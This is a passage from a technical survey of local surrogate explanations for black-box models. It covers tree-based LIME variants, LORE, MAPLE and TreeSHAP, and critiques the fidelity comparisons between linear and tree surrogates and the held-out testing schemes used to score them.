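A tree that explains one prediction can be smaller than TREPAN's because it has to match the network only near x0. The simplest way to build one is to keep most of LIME but replace the linear formula with a tree. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019) do this in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*. Their method, Tree-LIME, grows a CART regression tree on the probability of one class and uses the tree's depth as the penalty for complexity. It starts with a depth of 1 and adds levels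 until the error falls below a threshold or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

In one example, a network classified a photograph as an African chameleon with a probability of 0.9935. The tree predicts a probability of 0.991, the mean of the relevant leaf, if super-pixels 28, 22 and 30 are visible. A tree can represent a super-pixel that matters only when another one is visible, which a sum of separate attributions can't.

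*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of a network that assigned a photograph of a husky an 83 percent probability of being an Eskimo dog. LIME's two largest attributions were about 0.41 for segment 3 and 0.33 for segment 7. With only segment 3 visible, the probability was 77 percent, and adding segment 7 raised it only to 81 percent. The two segments are adjacent and probably contain much of the same information.

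Tree-LIME decides when to stop by comparing the tree's prediction with the network's on the explained image alone. Shi and colleagues report their results using the same kind of error. For one image, the network gave a probability of 0.4785 for "table lamp" and their tree predicted 0.4309, an error of 0.0476. A tree can have a small error on the explained image and still be wrong on every version of it with a super-pixel hidden.

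### Samples from both sides of the boundary

LIME's random perturbations can be a poor basis for a classification tree. If x0 lies far from the boundary between two decisions, nearly all the samples may get the same decision, and the tree has nothing to separate. LORE (local rule-based explanations), the method that Guidotti and colleagues introduced alongside the loan example, searches for inputs on both sides with a genetic algorithm. It breeds two populations of 500 each, one with the same decision as x0 and one with the opposite decision. The score for an input z in the first population is

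fitness(z) = 1[same decision as x0] + (1 − d(x0, z)) − 1[z = x0]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A different input with the same decision at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9. An exact copy of x0 scores only 1, and an input with the opposite decision scores less than 1. For the second population, the first term rewards the opposite decision instead.

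LORE starts with two populations, each made up of copies of x0. In every generation, it selects the highest-scoring inputs, swaps feature values between some pairs, and replaces some values with random draws from the feature's observed distribution. After ten generations, it pools the two populations, fits a classification tree to the network's decisions, and extracts a rule and its counterfactuals from the tree.

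Guidotti and colleagues print one explanation from Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants. The explanation's rule for a high-risk prediction includes the defendant's race, and one counterfactual changes only the race. If the black box really behaves this way, a user would want to know.

Half of the inputs in LORE's neighbourhood get the opposite decision from x0, even if such inputs are rare around x0, so the proportions in a leaf can't be used to estimate how often the network decides each way among real people. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, object that the genetic algorithm often produces samples unlike the real data in the region. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) adds that LORE's rules tend to be overcomplicated because trees are grown greedily. Guidotti and colleagues' fidelity score compares the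 tree with the black box on the same inputs they used to grow the tree, so it can't detect overfitting.

### One tree for several classes

Tree-LIME needs a separate tree for each class, and these trees may split on different features and give accounts that are hard to reconcile. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree grows one tree for all the classes of interest. Each leaf holds a list of probabilities, and the error on one sample is

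½ Σ (f_c − g_c)²

where the sum runs over the classes, and f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the network and the tree give to class c. The worst case is when each is certain of a different class. The sum is then 2, so the factor of ½ keeps the error between 0 and 1. The tree gets deeper until the weighted average error reaches a level that the user sets.

The main example is a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The network gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.56 percent, "golden retriever" 0.42 percent and "Labrador retriever" 0.02 percent. The tree first splits on whether the segment with the ball is visible. If it isn't, the tree then splits on a segment showing part of the dog's face, favouring a golden retriever if that segment is visible and a Labrador if it is hidden. Three separate linear formulas wouldn't show that the two breeds are competing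 predictions only when the ball is hidden.

### What LIMEtree guarantees

LIMEtree has an optional last step that corrects the leaves. For each leaf, it finds the version of the image that reaches the leaf with the fewest segments hidden, runs the network on it, and replaces the leaf's probabilities with the network's output. According to Sokol and Flach's lemma, the tree can then have perfect fidelity for explanations read from its structure, such as rules and counterfactuals, if the map from inputs to their interpretable descriptions is bijective, meaning that each description corresponds to exactly one input.

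Each leaf has exactly one least altered description, in which every segment not tested on the path is visible. If the map is bijective, this description corresponds to a single image, and the leaf now holds the network's output for that image. The network must also be deterministic, as the published version, *LIMETREE* (2025), makes explicit.

Images and text can meet the condition if the method always hides a segment in the same way or deletes a word from the same place. Tables with numerical features usually can't, because LIME sorts the numbers into bins. If a bin runs from −3 to 8, the values 5 and 7 have the same description, but the network may give them different outputs, in which case no single output is correct for the leaf.

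The guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary what-if questions. Suppose that an image has three segments and that a leaf's path requires segments 1 and 3 to be hidden. Two descriptions reach this leaf, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden:

| Description | Network's output | Leaf's value before correction | Leaf's value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

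The corrected leaf matches the network exactly on (0, 1, 0). But with all three segments hidden, the tree predicts 0.6 and the network predicts 0.1. The correction doubles the leaf's total squared error, from 0.125 to 0.25. *LIMETREE* reports the same side effect, and finds that corrected trees have to be deeper to match the overall fidelity of uncorrected ones.

A counterfactual can also be correct without being the smallest one. If this tree has no split on segment 2, an image with only segment 2 hidden reaches the same leaf as the original. The tree then gives both images the same prediction, even though the network's prediction might reverse.

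To cover every what-if question, the tree needs a leaf for each possible description, or 2^d leaves for d segments. That means 256 leaves for the tennis-ball photograph and over a million for 20 segments. Sokol and Flach describe such a tree as extreme overfitting. It is a lookup table of the network's outputs, with no held-out descriptions to test it on. When the tree is small, they suggest answering what-if questions by querying the network directly.

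"Perfect fidelity" covers less than the phrase suggests. The tree printed for the tennis-ball photograph has depth 2 and four leaves, so the lemma covers only 4 of the 256 possible images. The lemma also applies only to the chosen way of hiding segments. When Sokol and Flach hid everything except segment 3 of the husky by painting each hidden segment its average colour, the network gave "Eskimo dog" 77 percent, but when they painted the same segments black, it gave 9 percent. A corrected tree could match the network exactly in either setting, but the two trees would disagree with each other.

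### Choosing the depth and softening the splits

Li and colleagues' Tilia also replaces LIME with a regression tree. It chooses a depth from 2 to 10 by cross-validation, which repeatedly grows the tree on part of the perturbations and scores it on the rest. LIME's usual implementations lack this guard against overfitting. But a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so a reader may be able to follow only a single path.

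Li and colleagues argue that trees also give more stable explanations than linear formulas, because random variation in the samples doesn't change a split if the best question scores higher than the second-best by a large enough margin. In the example with |x|, the margin at the second level was zero. Margins are probably small for many numerical features too, because two thresholds close together divide the samples almost identically.

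Tilia computes each feature's attribution by adding up how much the splits on that feature reduce the error. This total can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers a class's probability. To add a sign, Li and colleagues keep the values positive for the predicted class and make them negative for all other classes, but this doesn't recover the direction of the feature's effect. A word that lowers the probability of the predicted class still gets a positive attribution if the tree splits on it. Li and colleagues tested Tilia on random forests (averages of many trees), a logistic regression and a decision tree, none of which is a neural network.

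*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) removes the jumps instead. Its method, NDT-LIME, grows an ordinary tree on LIME's samples and then rewrites it as a small neural network. The first layer has one unit for each question in the tree, which outputs 1 or −1 depending on the answer. The second layer has one unit for each leaf, which switches on only if all the answers match the path to that leaf. The output layer returns the mean of the leaf whose unit is on. At this stage, the network computes the same function as the tree.

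NDT-LIME then replaces each hard switch with tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ sets how sharp the change is. Gradient descent adjusts all the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce LIME's weighted error, which avoids choosing questions greedily, one at a time.

A simplified version of the one-question tree for |x| shows the effect. With γ = 1 and a single soft switch between the leaf means of 0.67 and 2.5, the surrogate is

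g(x) = 1.58 + 0.92 · tanh(x − 1.5)

At x0 = 1, its value is 1.16 and its slope is 0.72 before further training. The hard tree's slope there is zero, and the network's is 1.

Softening seems to obscure the tree's rules somewhat, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that it doesn't. Their experiments use γ = 1, at which a soft switch one unit from its threshold outputs 0.76 instead of 1. Other leaves therefore contribute to the prediction, and the rule along one path no longer describes the whole calculation.

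### Combining trees with linear formulas

Lahiri and Edakunni use a linear model tree, which divides up the inputs and has a separate linear formula in each leaf to follow the slope there. The path to a leaf gives the region where the explanation applies, and the formula's coefficients are the attributions. For |x|, a tree with one split at zero and the formulas −x and x reproduces the network exactly, so the attribution at x0 = 1 is 1, the correct slope. ReLU networks are also linear within each region, but the boundaries of their regions can be diagonal, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate those in steps.

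Lahiri and Edakunni's main example explains a random forest's predictions about loans. The path requires more than 3.5 recently opened accounts and credit use of at most 81.4. If credit use were above that limit, the borrower would fall into the neighbouring leaf, which has a different formula and different top features. The path's conditions therefore show where the explanation stops applying.

MAPLE, which Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, introduced, uses trees only to define the neighbourhood. To explain a network, it first grows a random forest on the training inputs, with the network's predictions as the targets. Two inputs count as close if they often end up in the same leaf. The weight of training input x_i is

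w(x_i, x0) = (1/K) Σ c_k(x_i, x0) / n_k(x0)

where the sum runs over the K trees, c_k is 1 if x_i and x0 share a leaf in tree k and 0 otherwise, and n_k is the number of training inputs in x0's leaf. Suppose that there are two trees. In the first, x0 shares a leaf with inputs A and B, and in the second with A, C, D and E. A gets a weight of ½(½ + ¼) = 0.375, B gets 0.25, and the others get 0.125 each.

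MAPLE then ranks the features by how much splitting on them at the root of the trees reduces the error. It keeps the top few, choosing the number by accuracy on held-out data, and fits a linear formula to them by weighted least squares. This formula is the explanation, so the reader gets the same kind of explanation as from LIME. LIME's kernel treats distances the same way regardless of how the network behaves, while MAPLE's forest mostly ignores features that don't affect the predictions. MAPLE has no σ to set, although the size of the leaves must play a similar role.

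This kind of neighbourhood can hide jumps in the network's output. If the output jumps at some value of a feature, the trees will split there, and all the heavily weighted inputs will lie on x0's side of the jump. The output is flat on that side, so the feature gets a coefficient of zero even though a small change in it could change the prediction a lot. Plumb and colleagues suggest plotting the weighted inputs for each feature. If they lie mostly to one side of x0, there is probably a jump nearby.

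### How TreeSHAP differs

All the methods above fit trees to a model's outputs. TreeSHAP instead computes attributions from the splits and leaf values of a model that already consists of trees, so it can't be applied to a neural network.

The attributions are Shapley values, which come from the game-theory rule behind KernelSHAP. They depend on what the model would predict on average if it knew only some of the features. Estimating these averages takes many queries for most models, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computes them for a tree by walking down its branches. The algorithm follows the input's branch when a node splits on a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training samples that went each way.

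Repeating this for every subset of M features takes on the order of T·L·M·2^M steps for T trees with L leaves each. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reduces this to T·L·D², where D is the tree depth, by tracking all the subsets in one pass. With 100 trees, 32 leaves, a depth of 5 and 20 features, the estimate falls from about 67 billion steps to 80,000.

The result is exact once the user has defined "unknown". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes a path-dependent version, which uses the sample counts in the tree, from an interventional version, which averages over a reference dataset. The two versions give different attributions when features are correlated.

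Users of a tree-based model can still choose to explain it with a surrogate model. A random forest, for example, may have hundreds of trees, which are readable individually but too numerous to understand together. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares surrogate models with methods that extract a small set of rules from the forest.

One can also run TreeSHAP on a surrogate tree that imitates a network, but the attributions then describe the surrogate. The one-question tree for |x| predicts 0.67 at x0 = 1 and 1.4 on average over the five samples, so TreeSHAP gives x an attribution of −0.73. The same calculation on the network gives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The difference comes entirely from the tree's poor fit to the network, not from an error in TreeSHAP.

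## Comparing linear and tree-based explainers

Papers that propose a tree or a spline as a surrogate usually compare it with LIME's linear formula, and the new surrogate usually gets the higher fidelity score. But the ranking often changes with the samples, so a higher score may be weak evidence about the surrogate itself.

### Eight datasets

In March 2026, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared surrogates on eight tabular datasets, each with its own neural network of four hidden layers. They scored each surrogate by its R² against the network's outputs on perturbations around each explained input. The table gives their results for LIME's linear surrogate, an ordinary regression tree and their neural decision tree, which has soft splits. The last column gives results for GLIME, a linear method by Tan and colleagues that samples closer to x0.

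| Dataset | Linear (LIME) | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | Linear (GLIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.640 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.420 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
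| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The ordinary tree beats LIME's linear surrogate on six of the eight datasets. The gap is 0.59 on California Housing but only 0.07 on Wine, which is less than the reported spread of either score. On Diabetes and Ames Housing, the linear surrogate is ahead by more than 0.3. The neural tree beats both on every dataset except Ames Housing.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos conclude that the choice of surrogate matters most and that other LIME variants score poorly because they keep a linear surrogate. GLIME's results don't fit this well, because it also keeps a linear surrogate yet beats LIME on all eight datasets and the ordinary tree on six. The table has no tree fitted to GLIME's samples, so it can't show which surrogate is better when both have good samples. GLIME's scores may also be for a different, easier neighbourhood.

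The linear surrogate's fidelity of 0.297 on California Housing is oddly low. Eshbaugh's had a fidelity of about 0.65 on the same dataset, even though it had to cover most of the state's districts, not just the area around one. Eshbaugh's network was different, with only one hidden layer, but Eshbaugh also scored the surrogate on real districts. Perturbing each feature separately can produce districts with more bedrooms than rooms, and the network's output may vary wildly on those.

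### Better samples or a better surrogate

*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, from December 2025, compares LIME with LEMON, which fits a linear formula to N-ball samples, and with a spline fitted to the same kind of samples. LIME and LEMON differ mainly in sampling, while LEMON and the spline differ in the surrogate, so the comparison can separate the two effects. The experiments cover five datasets, six kernel widths and three models: a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network with three hidden layers. The score is the root mean squared error (RMSE) on 50,000 fresh samples from each region.

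LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's on average, and the spline's was 32 percent lower than LEMON's. If LIME's error is 100, LEMON's is about 53 and the spline's about 36, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement from LIME to the spline came from LEMON's sampling.

The 32 percent reduction is an average over all three models. Calculated from the published errors, the average reduction is about 23 percent for the neural network and 47 percent for the random forest. For the neural network, the spline did slightly worse than LEMON in 2 of the 30 combinations of dataset and width.

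LIME was a weak baseline in some of these tests. On the Liver dataset with a width of 4, its RMSE for the network was 0.908, while a surrogate that always outputs 0.5 could never have an RMSE above 0.5, because the network's outputs are probabilities. The comparison with LEMON is more informative, but mainly about the size of the improvement, because the spline was almost certain to do better. Subtracting the hinge max(0, t − x) from max(0, x − t) gives the straight line x − t, so a spline with enough terms can reproduce any linear formula, and the best spline can't fit worse than the best line on the same inputs. A tree doesn't have this advantage, because no finite tree can reproduce a slope.

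Li and colleagues found that changing the sampler can reverse the ranking of linear and tree surrogates. They explained random forests with LIME's linear surrogate and with Tilia's tree. With LIME's sampler, the tree had the higher R² for all 21 classes in eight datasets. Six of the datasets have only two classes, whose probabilities sum to 1 and therefore get the same R², so the 21 classes give 15 separate results. They then repeated the comparison with CALIME, a sampler designed to preserve the causal relationships between features.

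| Dataset | Linear, LIME's sampler | Tree, LIME's sampler | Linear, CALIME | Tree, CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Tecator | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The two surrogates scored almost the same on every dataset with a third sampler, DLIME, which uses clusters of real data. Li and colleagues suggest that structured samplers limit the variety of the samples, which leaves less for a flexible surrogate to capture. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the tree would do so much worse than the linear surrogate.

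Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used a different Diabetes dataset, with 442 records and a numerical outcome. The one here has 768 records and a yes-or-no outcome, so the opposite rankings under LIME's sampler are not a contradiction.

### The ranking reverses on |x|

The network for |x| shows the same kind of reversal without sampling noise. Suppose the test inputs are uniform over [−2, 2]. The network's output then has mean 1 and variance 1/3. The two arms of |x| slope in opposite directions, so the best linear fit is the flat line g(x) = 1, which has an R² of 0.

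A tree with cuts at −1 and 1 does much better. It predicts 1.5 in the two outer leaves and 0.5 in the middle one. Within each leaf, the network's outputs vary evenly over a range of length 1, so the mean squared error is 1/12:

R² = 1 − (1/12) / (1/3) = 0.75

If we test only on [0, 2], the mean output is still 1 and the variance is still 1/3. The tree's error is still 1/12, so it scores 0.75 again. But the network computes x on this interval, and a line can match that exactly.

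| Surrogate | R² on [−2, 2] | R² on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Best line for each region | 0 | 1 |
| g(x) = x in both regions | −7 | 1 |
| Tree with cuts at −1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The middle row shows that the reversal occurs even without refitting the line. The explanation "the output rises one for one with x" fits perfectly on the narrow region but fits far worse than a constant on the wide one.

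Which ranking matters depends on what the user wants to know. At x0 = 1, the line correctly predicts the effect of a small change in x, but the tree better predicts what happens if x becomes negative. The same problem can arise with real data. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate did much worse in the poorest tenth of California districts than elsewhere, so a tree with the same moderate fidelity everywhere could be more faithful than the linear surrogate in those districts but less faithful in most others.

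### Scores on the fitting points

The most one-sided result comes from *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026), which explained four classifiers that detect attacks in internet traffic. It tested ridge regression, a regression tree and a random forest as surrogates, with 5,000 perturbations per explanation and 30 runs for each setting. The tree's R² was about 1.000 with three of the five sampling distributions. The forest's R² fell to about 0.85 in some settings, and ridge regression's fell as low as 0.047.

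The surrogate tree appears to have memorised the points it was fitted to. The paper mentions neither a depth limit for the tree nor a separate set of perturbations for scoring. A random forest can't memorise its fitting points as easily as an unlimited tree can, because each of its trees normally grows on a resample that leaves out about 37 percent of the points. On fresh points, a forest usually predicts better than a single tree. Scoring on the fitting points would explain why the tree was perfect and the forest was not.

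The explanations also varied more between runs than the scores suggest. For one classifier, the tree surrogate had an R² of about 1.000, but the average overlap between the top ten features from different runs was 0.71, so two runs typically shared eight or nine of the ten. The study explained only three test inputs, and none of its classifiers was a neural network.

The comparisons differ in what they use as test points:

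| Study | Models explained | Inputs used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Neural networks | Perturbations, with no statement that they are separate from the fitting ones |
| *Beyond Linear Surrogates* | Naive Bayes, random forest, neural network | 50,000 fresh draws from the spline's and LEMON's neighbourhood |
| Li and colleagues | Mostly random forests | Perturbations; tuning sets aside 20 percent, but the reported score may include the rest |
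| Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene | Decision tree, nearest neighbours, random forest, boosted trees | Perturbations, apparently the fitting ones |
| Sokol and Flach | Image networks and tabular models | For images, every masked version, all of them also used for fitting |
| Shi and colleagues | Random forest and image network | The explained image alone |

Only *Beyond Linear Surrogates* clearly tests its explainers on points that weren't used to fit them. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's results probably don't come from pure memorisation, since their ordinary tree scores only 0.395 on Wine, but the scores could still be somewhat too high. Shi and colleagues alone measure error on a real input. On the table-lamp photograph, the linear surrogate's error was 0.148, about three times the tree's.

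Sokol and Flach use every masked version, which leaves no others on which the surrogate could fail. Their score is therefore exact for that way of hiding segments.

### Size and readability

Sokol and Flach found that LIMEtree had higher fidelity than LIME with two-thirds of the complexity, for both images and tabular data. They measured a linear formula's complexity by its number of non-zero coefficients and a tree's by its depth, each divided by the number of features. LIME used all the features in this comparison, so for an image with nine segments it would have nine coefficients for each class, and a tree with two-thirds of the complexity would have a depth of 6. But such a tree can have 64 leaves, so a reader wouldn't consider it the smaller explanation.

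A flexible surrogate often scores higher because it has more parts. For |x| on [0, 2], a tree with k equal leaves has an R² of 1 − 1/k². It needs 10 leaves to reach 0.99 and 100 to reach 0.9999, and each leaf adds another rule to read. A line fits perfectly with one slope and one constant. Extra hinges improve a spline's score in a similar way, and products of hinges are even harder to read. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* doesn't report how many terms its splines used, so it's unclear how much the 32 percent improvement reduced readability.

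Sokol and Flach showed eight people explanations of an image with three objects. The participants answered 25 percent more questions correctly with LIMEtree than with LIME. However, all of them rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and all rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand difficult or very difficult. They found this difficult even though a tree over three segments has at most eight leaves and six of them had a background in machine learning. With so few participants, the study is only weak evidence that the tree improves accuracy.

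Flexibility can also make an explanation less repeatable. On Digits, the similarity between explanations from repeated runs was 0.980 for LIME's linear surrogate and 0.816 for the neural tree, where 1 means that the attributions have the same proportions in every run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method only once can't tell whether that run produced one of the more faithful explanations.

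### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives every surrogate the same neighbourhood, number of queries, opportunity for tuning, explanation size and output scale.

To compare surrogates on the same neighbourhood, the tester can fit them all to one set of perturbations and score them on a second set from the same sampler. If each method has its own sampler, as GLIME and CALIME do, the tester should also try every surrogate with every sampler. Li and colleagues come closest to doing this, and they would not otherwise have found the reversal on Diabetes.

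The number of queries matters because flexible surrogates need more data. A linear formula with 10 features has 11 numbers to estimate. With 5,000 perturbations, a tree with 1,024 leaves, the most that Tilia allows, would have only about five per leaf. Linear formulas therefore have the advantage when queries are few and trees when there are many, so comparing them at a single query budget can't show which is better.

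Comparisons often tune one explainer more carefully than the other. Li and colleagues tune the depth of their tree but run LIME with its default settings, so the default ridge penalty may explain some of LIME's low scores. A fair comparison should also tune the linear surrogate's penalty on held-out perturbations. It could tune the kernel width for the surrogate's fitting weights too, but the region used for scoring has to stay fixed. Otherwise a method can raise its score by shrinking that region, as S-LIME could.

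Matching explanations by size is harder, because a coefficient, a leaf and a hinge aren't equally difficult to read. The best option is probably to report fidelity at several sizes, as Sokol and Flach do for tree depth, and let readers judge how much extra fidelity justifies another level of the tree.

The scale of the network's outputs affects both the score and the fit. RMSE shrinks along with the outputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports that LIME's RMSE for the network on the Diabetes data was 0.018 at a width of 0.1 and 0.465 at a width of 4. But the output presumably varies much less in the smaller region, so a constant might have had nearly as low an error there. R² corrects for this by dividing the squared error by the variance of the outputs. A 32 percent cut in RMSE reduces the squared error by 54 percent, which would raise an R² of 0.20 to 0.63, or an R² of 0.80 to 0.91.

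Changing the scale of the output can make a linear surrogate exact. Li and colleagues also explained a logistic regression that classifies book reviews, and LIME's R² was 0.91 to 0.92, compared with more than 0.99 for the tree. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word to get the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then converts the sum to a probability p. A linear surrogate of the log-odds could therefore match the model perfectly. LIME's R² was lower because it fitted a linear function to the probabilities, which do not change linearly with that sum.

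## Testing on held-out inputs

Even with the neighbourhood fixed, the tester has to decide which inputs count as held-out. These can be new perturbations from the surrogate's own neighbourhood, points from a region the tester picked separately, or other real inputs, such as a different patient's record. Each choice exposes different faults, so a surrogate can pass one test and fail another.

### Fresh draws from the same neighbourhood

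Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as the surrogate's average squared error over the neighbourhood:

F(f, g, N) = E[(g(z) − f(z))²], with z drawn from N

N is the distribution of inputs around x0. F is a squared error, so lower is better despite its name. For a held-out test, the tester fits g to one set of draws from N and estimates F on another. *ABLE* (2025), which introduces a local explainer, uses this test with R² in place of the squared error. It adds bounded random noise to the explained input and splits the noisy points into a training set and an evaluation set. However, it scores each rival explainer on draws from that explainer's own neighbourhood, so some of the difference in R² may come from the neighbourhoods rather than the explainers.

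A large error on fresh draws has two possible causes. If g's error was much smaller on the draws used to fit it, g overfitted them. If the error was about equally large on both sets, g is too simple for the neighbourhood. Overfitting is easy to fix here because, as Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, the tester knows N and can get the network to label any number of draws. A large enough sample closes the gap between the two errors. They don't consider this an interesting test of generalization.

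Fresh draws also can't show whether N was a good choice. For the |x| network, the surrogate g(x) = x has no error on any draw from [0, 2], although it fails for negative inputs.

Some papers shrink the neighbourhood N to the explained input x0 alone, which gives point fidelity, (g(x0) − f(x0))². A surrogate that always outputs the constant f(x0) gets a perfect score, although it gives every feature an attribution of zero. Plumb's earlier paper on MAPLE called this measure misleading because it doesn't test the explanation elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

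Plumb and colleagues also use neighbourhood fidelity to train networks that are easier to explain. They add to the training loss a penalty that grows when a linear formula fits the network badly around a training input. The network might become nearly linear only around the inputs where it was penalised, so they explain test inputs that the network never trained on, rather than only holding inputs out from the surrogate. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty often cut the explanations' errors by more than half, and the smallest improvements were around 25 percent.

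### A region chosen separately

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, fix the test region after fitting the surrogate, and without regard to how they fitted it. Their score, local fidelity, applies to classifiers:

LocalFid(x0, g) = Acc(f(z), g(z)), with z uniform within distance r of x0

Acc can be any measure of accuracy. They use AUC, the probability that g gives a higher score to a random input from the network's positive class than to a random one from its negative class. They express r as a fraction of the distance from x0 to the farthest input in the dataset.

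The same idea works for numerical outputs. For |x| and g(x) = x, with test points uniform around x0 = 1, the results are:

| Radius r | Test region | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 3 | [−2, 4] | 1.78 | −0.45 |

The score falls as the region extends past the bend at zero, so trying several radii shows roughly how far the explanation holds.

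Laugel and colleagues found the opposite pattern for LIME, whose local fidelity was clearly worse at small radii than at large ones. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain three of its predictions. LIME drew its samples from the whole dataset, and its linear boundaries followed the overall direction of the forest's boundary instead of the part near each explained input. A test on fresh draws from LIME's sampler could easily miss this fault, because those draws would also come from the whole dataset.

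Their alternative, Local Surrogate (LS), searches outward from x0 until it finds an input that gets a different decision. It then draws samples uniformly from a ball around that input and fits the surrogate to them. The table gives the average local fidelity at r = 0.05. "Tuned LIME" has a kernel width chosen for each dataset to maximise performance.

| Dataset | LIME | Tuned LIME | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
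| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

LS fits its surrogate around the boundary, but the test points in this comparison surround x0, so fitting there doesn't give LS an easier test region. All the models were random forests, though, so the size of the advantage may be different for neural networks.

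If a region is too small to reach the network's decision boundary, the network gives every test point the same decision. AUC is then undefined, and a surrogate that always gives that decision has perfect accuracy. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that their score needs adjusting for such cases.

The same test points can also test different explainers in different ways. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, for example, the test points come from the neighbourhood used by LEMON and the spline, so LIME's high error may partly be due to testing it in a different region from the one it was fitted on.

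### Borrowing a neighbour's explanation

People often apply an explanation to cases other than the one it was made for. A loan officer who has read why the network rejected one applicant may expect the same reasons to apply to a similar applicant. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, test this with a score they call generalized fidelity:

1. Split the real inputs into a training set and a test set. They use 75 percent for training.
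2. Fit linear explanations at the training inputs.
3. For each test input t, find the nearest training input, n(t), by Euclidean distance.
4. Apply the explanation made at n(t) to t, and compare the result with the network's output f(t).

Over the whole test set, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(t) − g_n(t)(t))² / Σ(f(t) − f̄)²

where g_n(t) is the borrowed explanation and f̄ is the network's mean output on the test inputs.

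Suppose the training inputs for the |x| network are −1 and 0.5, with the explanations −x and x. Each explanation is exact within 0.4 of its own input, so both would pass a test on new inputs drawn from those ranges. But a test input at −0.2 is closer to 0.5 than to −1, so it gets the explanation x. This predicts −0.2, while the network outputs 0.2.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the slopes are right. Suppose the training inputs are 0.1 apart from −2 to 2, and each explanation is just the network's output at its own input, with no slope. These explanations would still get an R² of 0.998 on test inputs spread evenly over the same range, because the nearest training input is never more than 0.05 away. The tester should therefore check how much better the borrowed explanation predicts than the neighbour's output alone.

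A low score is also ambiguous. Ramamurthy and colleagues justify using the nearest neighbour by noting that LIME fits each explanation to work near its own training input. But one of their datasets has 128 features, and with that many the nearest training input may be far away. The explanation could be accurate near its training input and still fail on the test input. Plotting the error against the distance between the two inputs would help distinguish this case from one where the explanation is inaccurate even near its training input.

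Ramamurthy and colleagues use the score to evaluate MAME, a method that merges the explanations of individual inputs step by step until one remains for the whole dataset. They compared it with two other ways of reducing many LIME explanations to a few, using neural networks trained on five datasets. MAME scored highest on the four classification datasets when only a few explanations were allowed. On the fifth dataset, on cars' fuel economy, it tied with one of the other methods. Each local fit used only ten perturbations, so merging may have helped partly by pooling scarce data.

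Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, apply the same nearest-neighbour rule to twelve datasets. Their method picks a few explanations from a large set. In the main results, five explanations predicted the model's outputs on test inputs about as well as all 500, and sometimes better, which suggests that many local explanations are redundant. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, a single linear formula for the whole neural network had a lower test error than the full sets of local linear explanations. The local explanations had fitted the training inputs better, so a comparison on those inputs alone would have picked the explanations with the higher test error.

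### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues developed a related score with a mathematical guarantee. They call the input where an explanation is made the source, s, and the input where it is tested the target, t. If g_s is the surrogate made at s, neighbourhood fidelity averaged over the data is

NF = E[(f(t) − g_s(t))²], with s drawn from the real data and t drawn near s

Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity swaps the two draws:

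MNF = E[(f(t) − g_s(t))²], with t drawn from the real data and s drawn near t

MNF uses the same formula inside the brackets, but its targets are always real inputs. Its sources can be artificial, unlike those of generalized fidelity. Lower values are again better.

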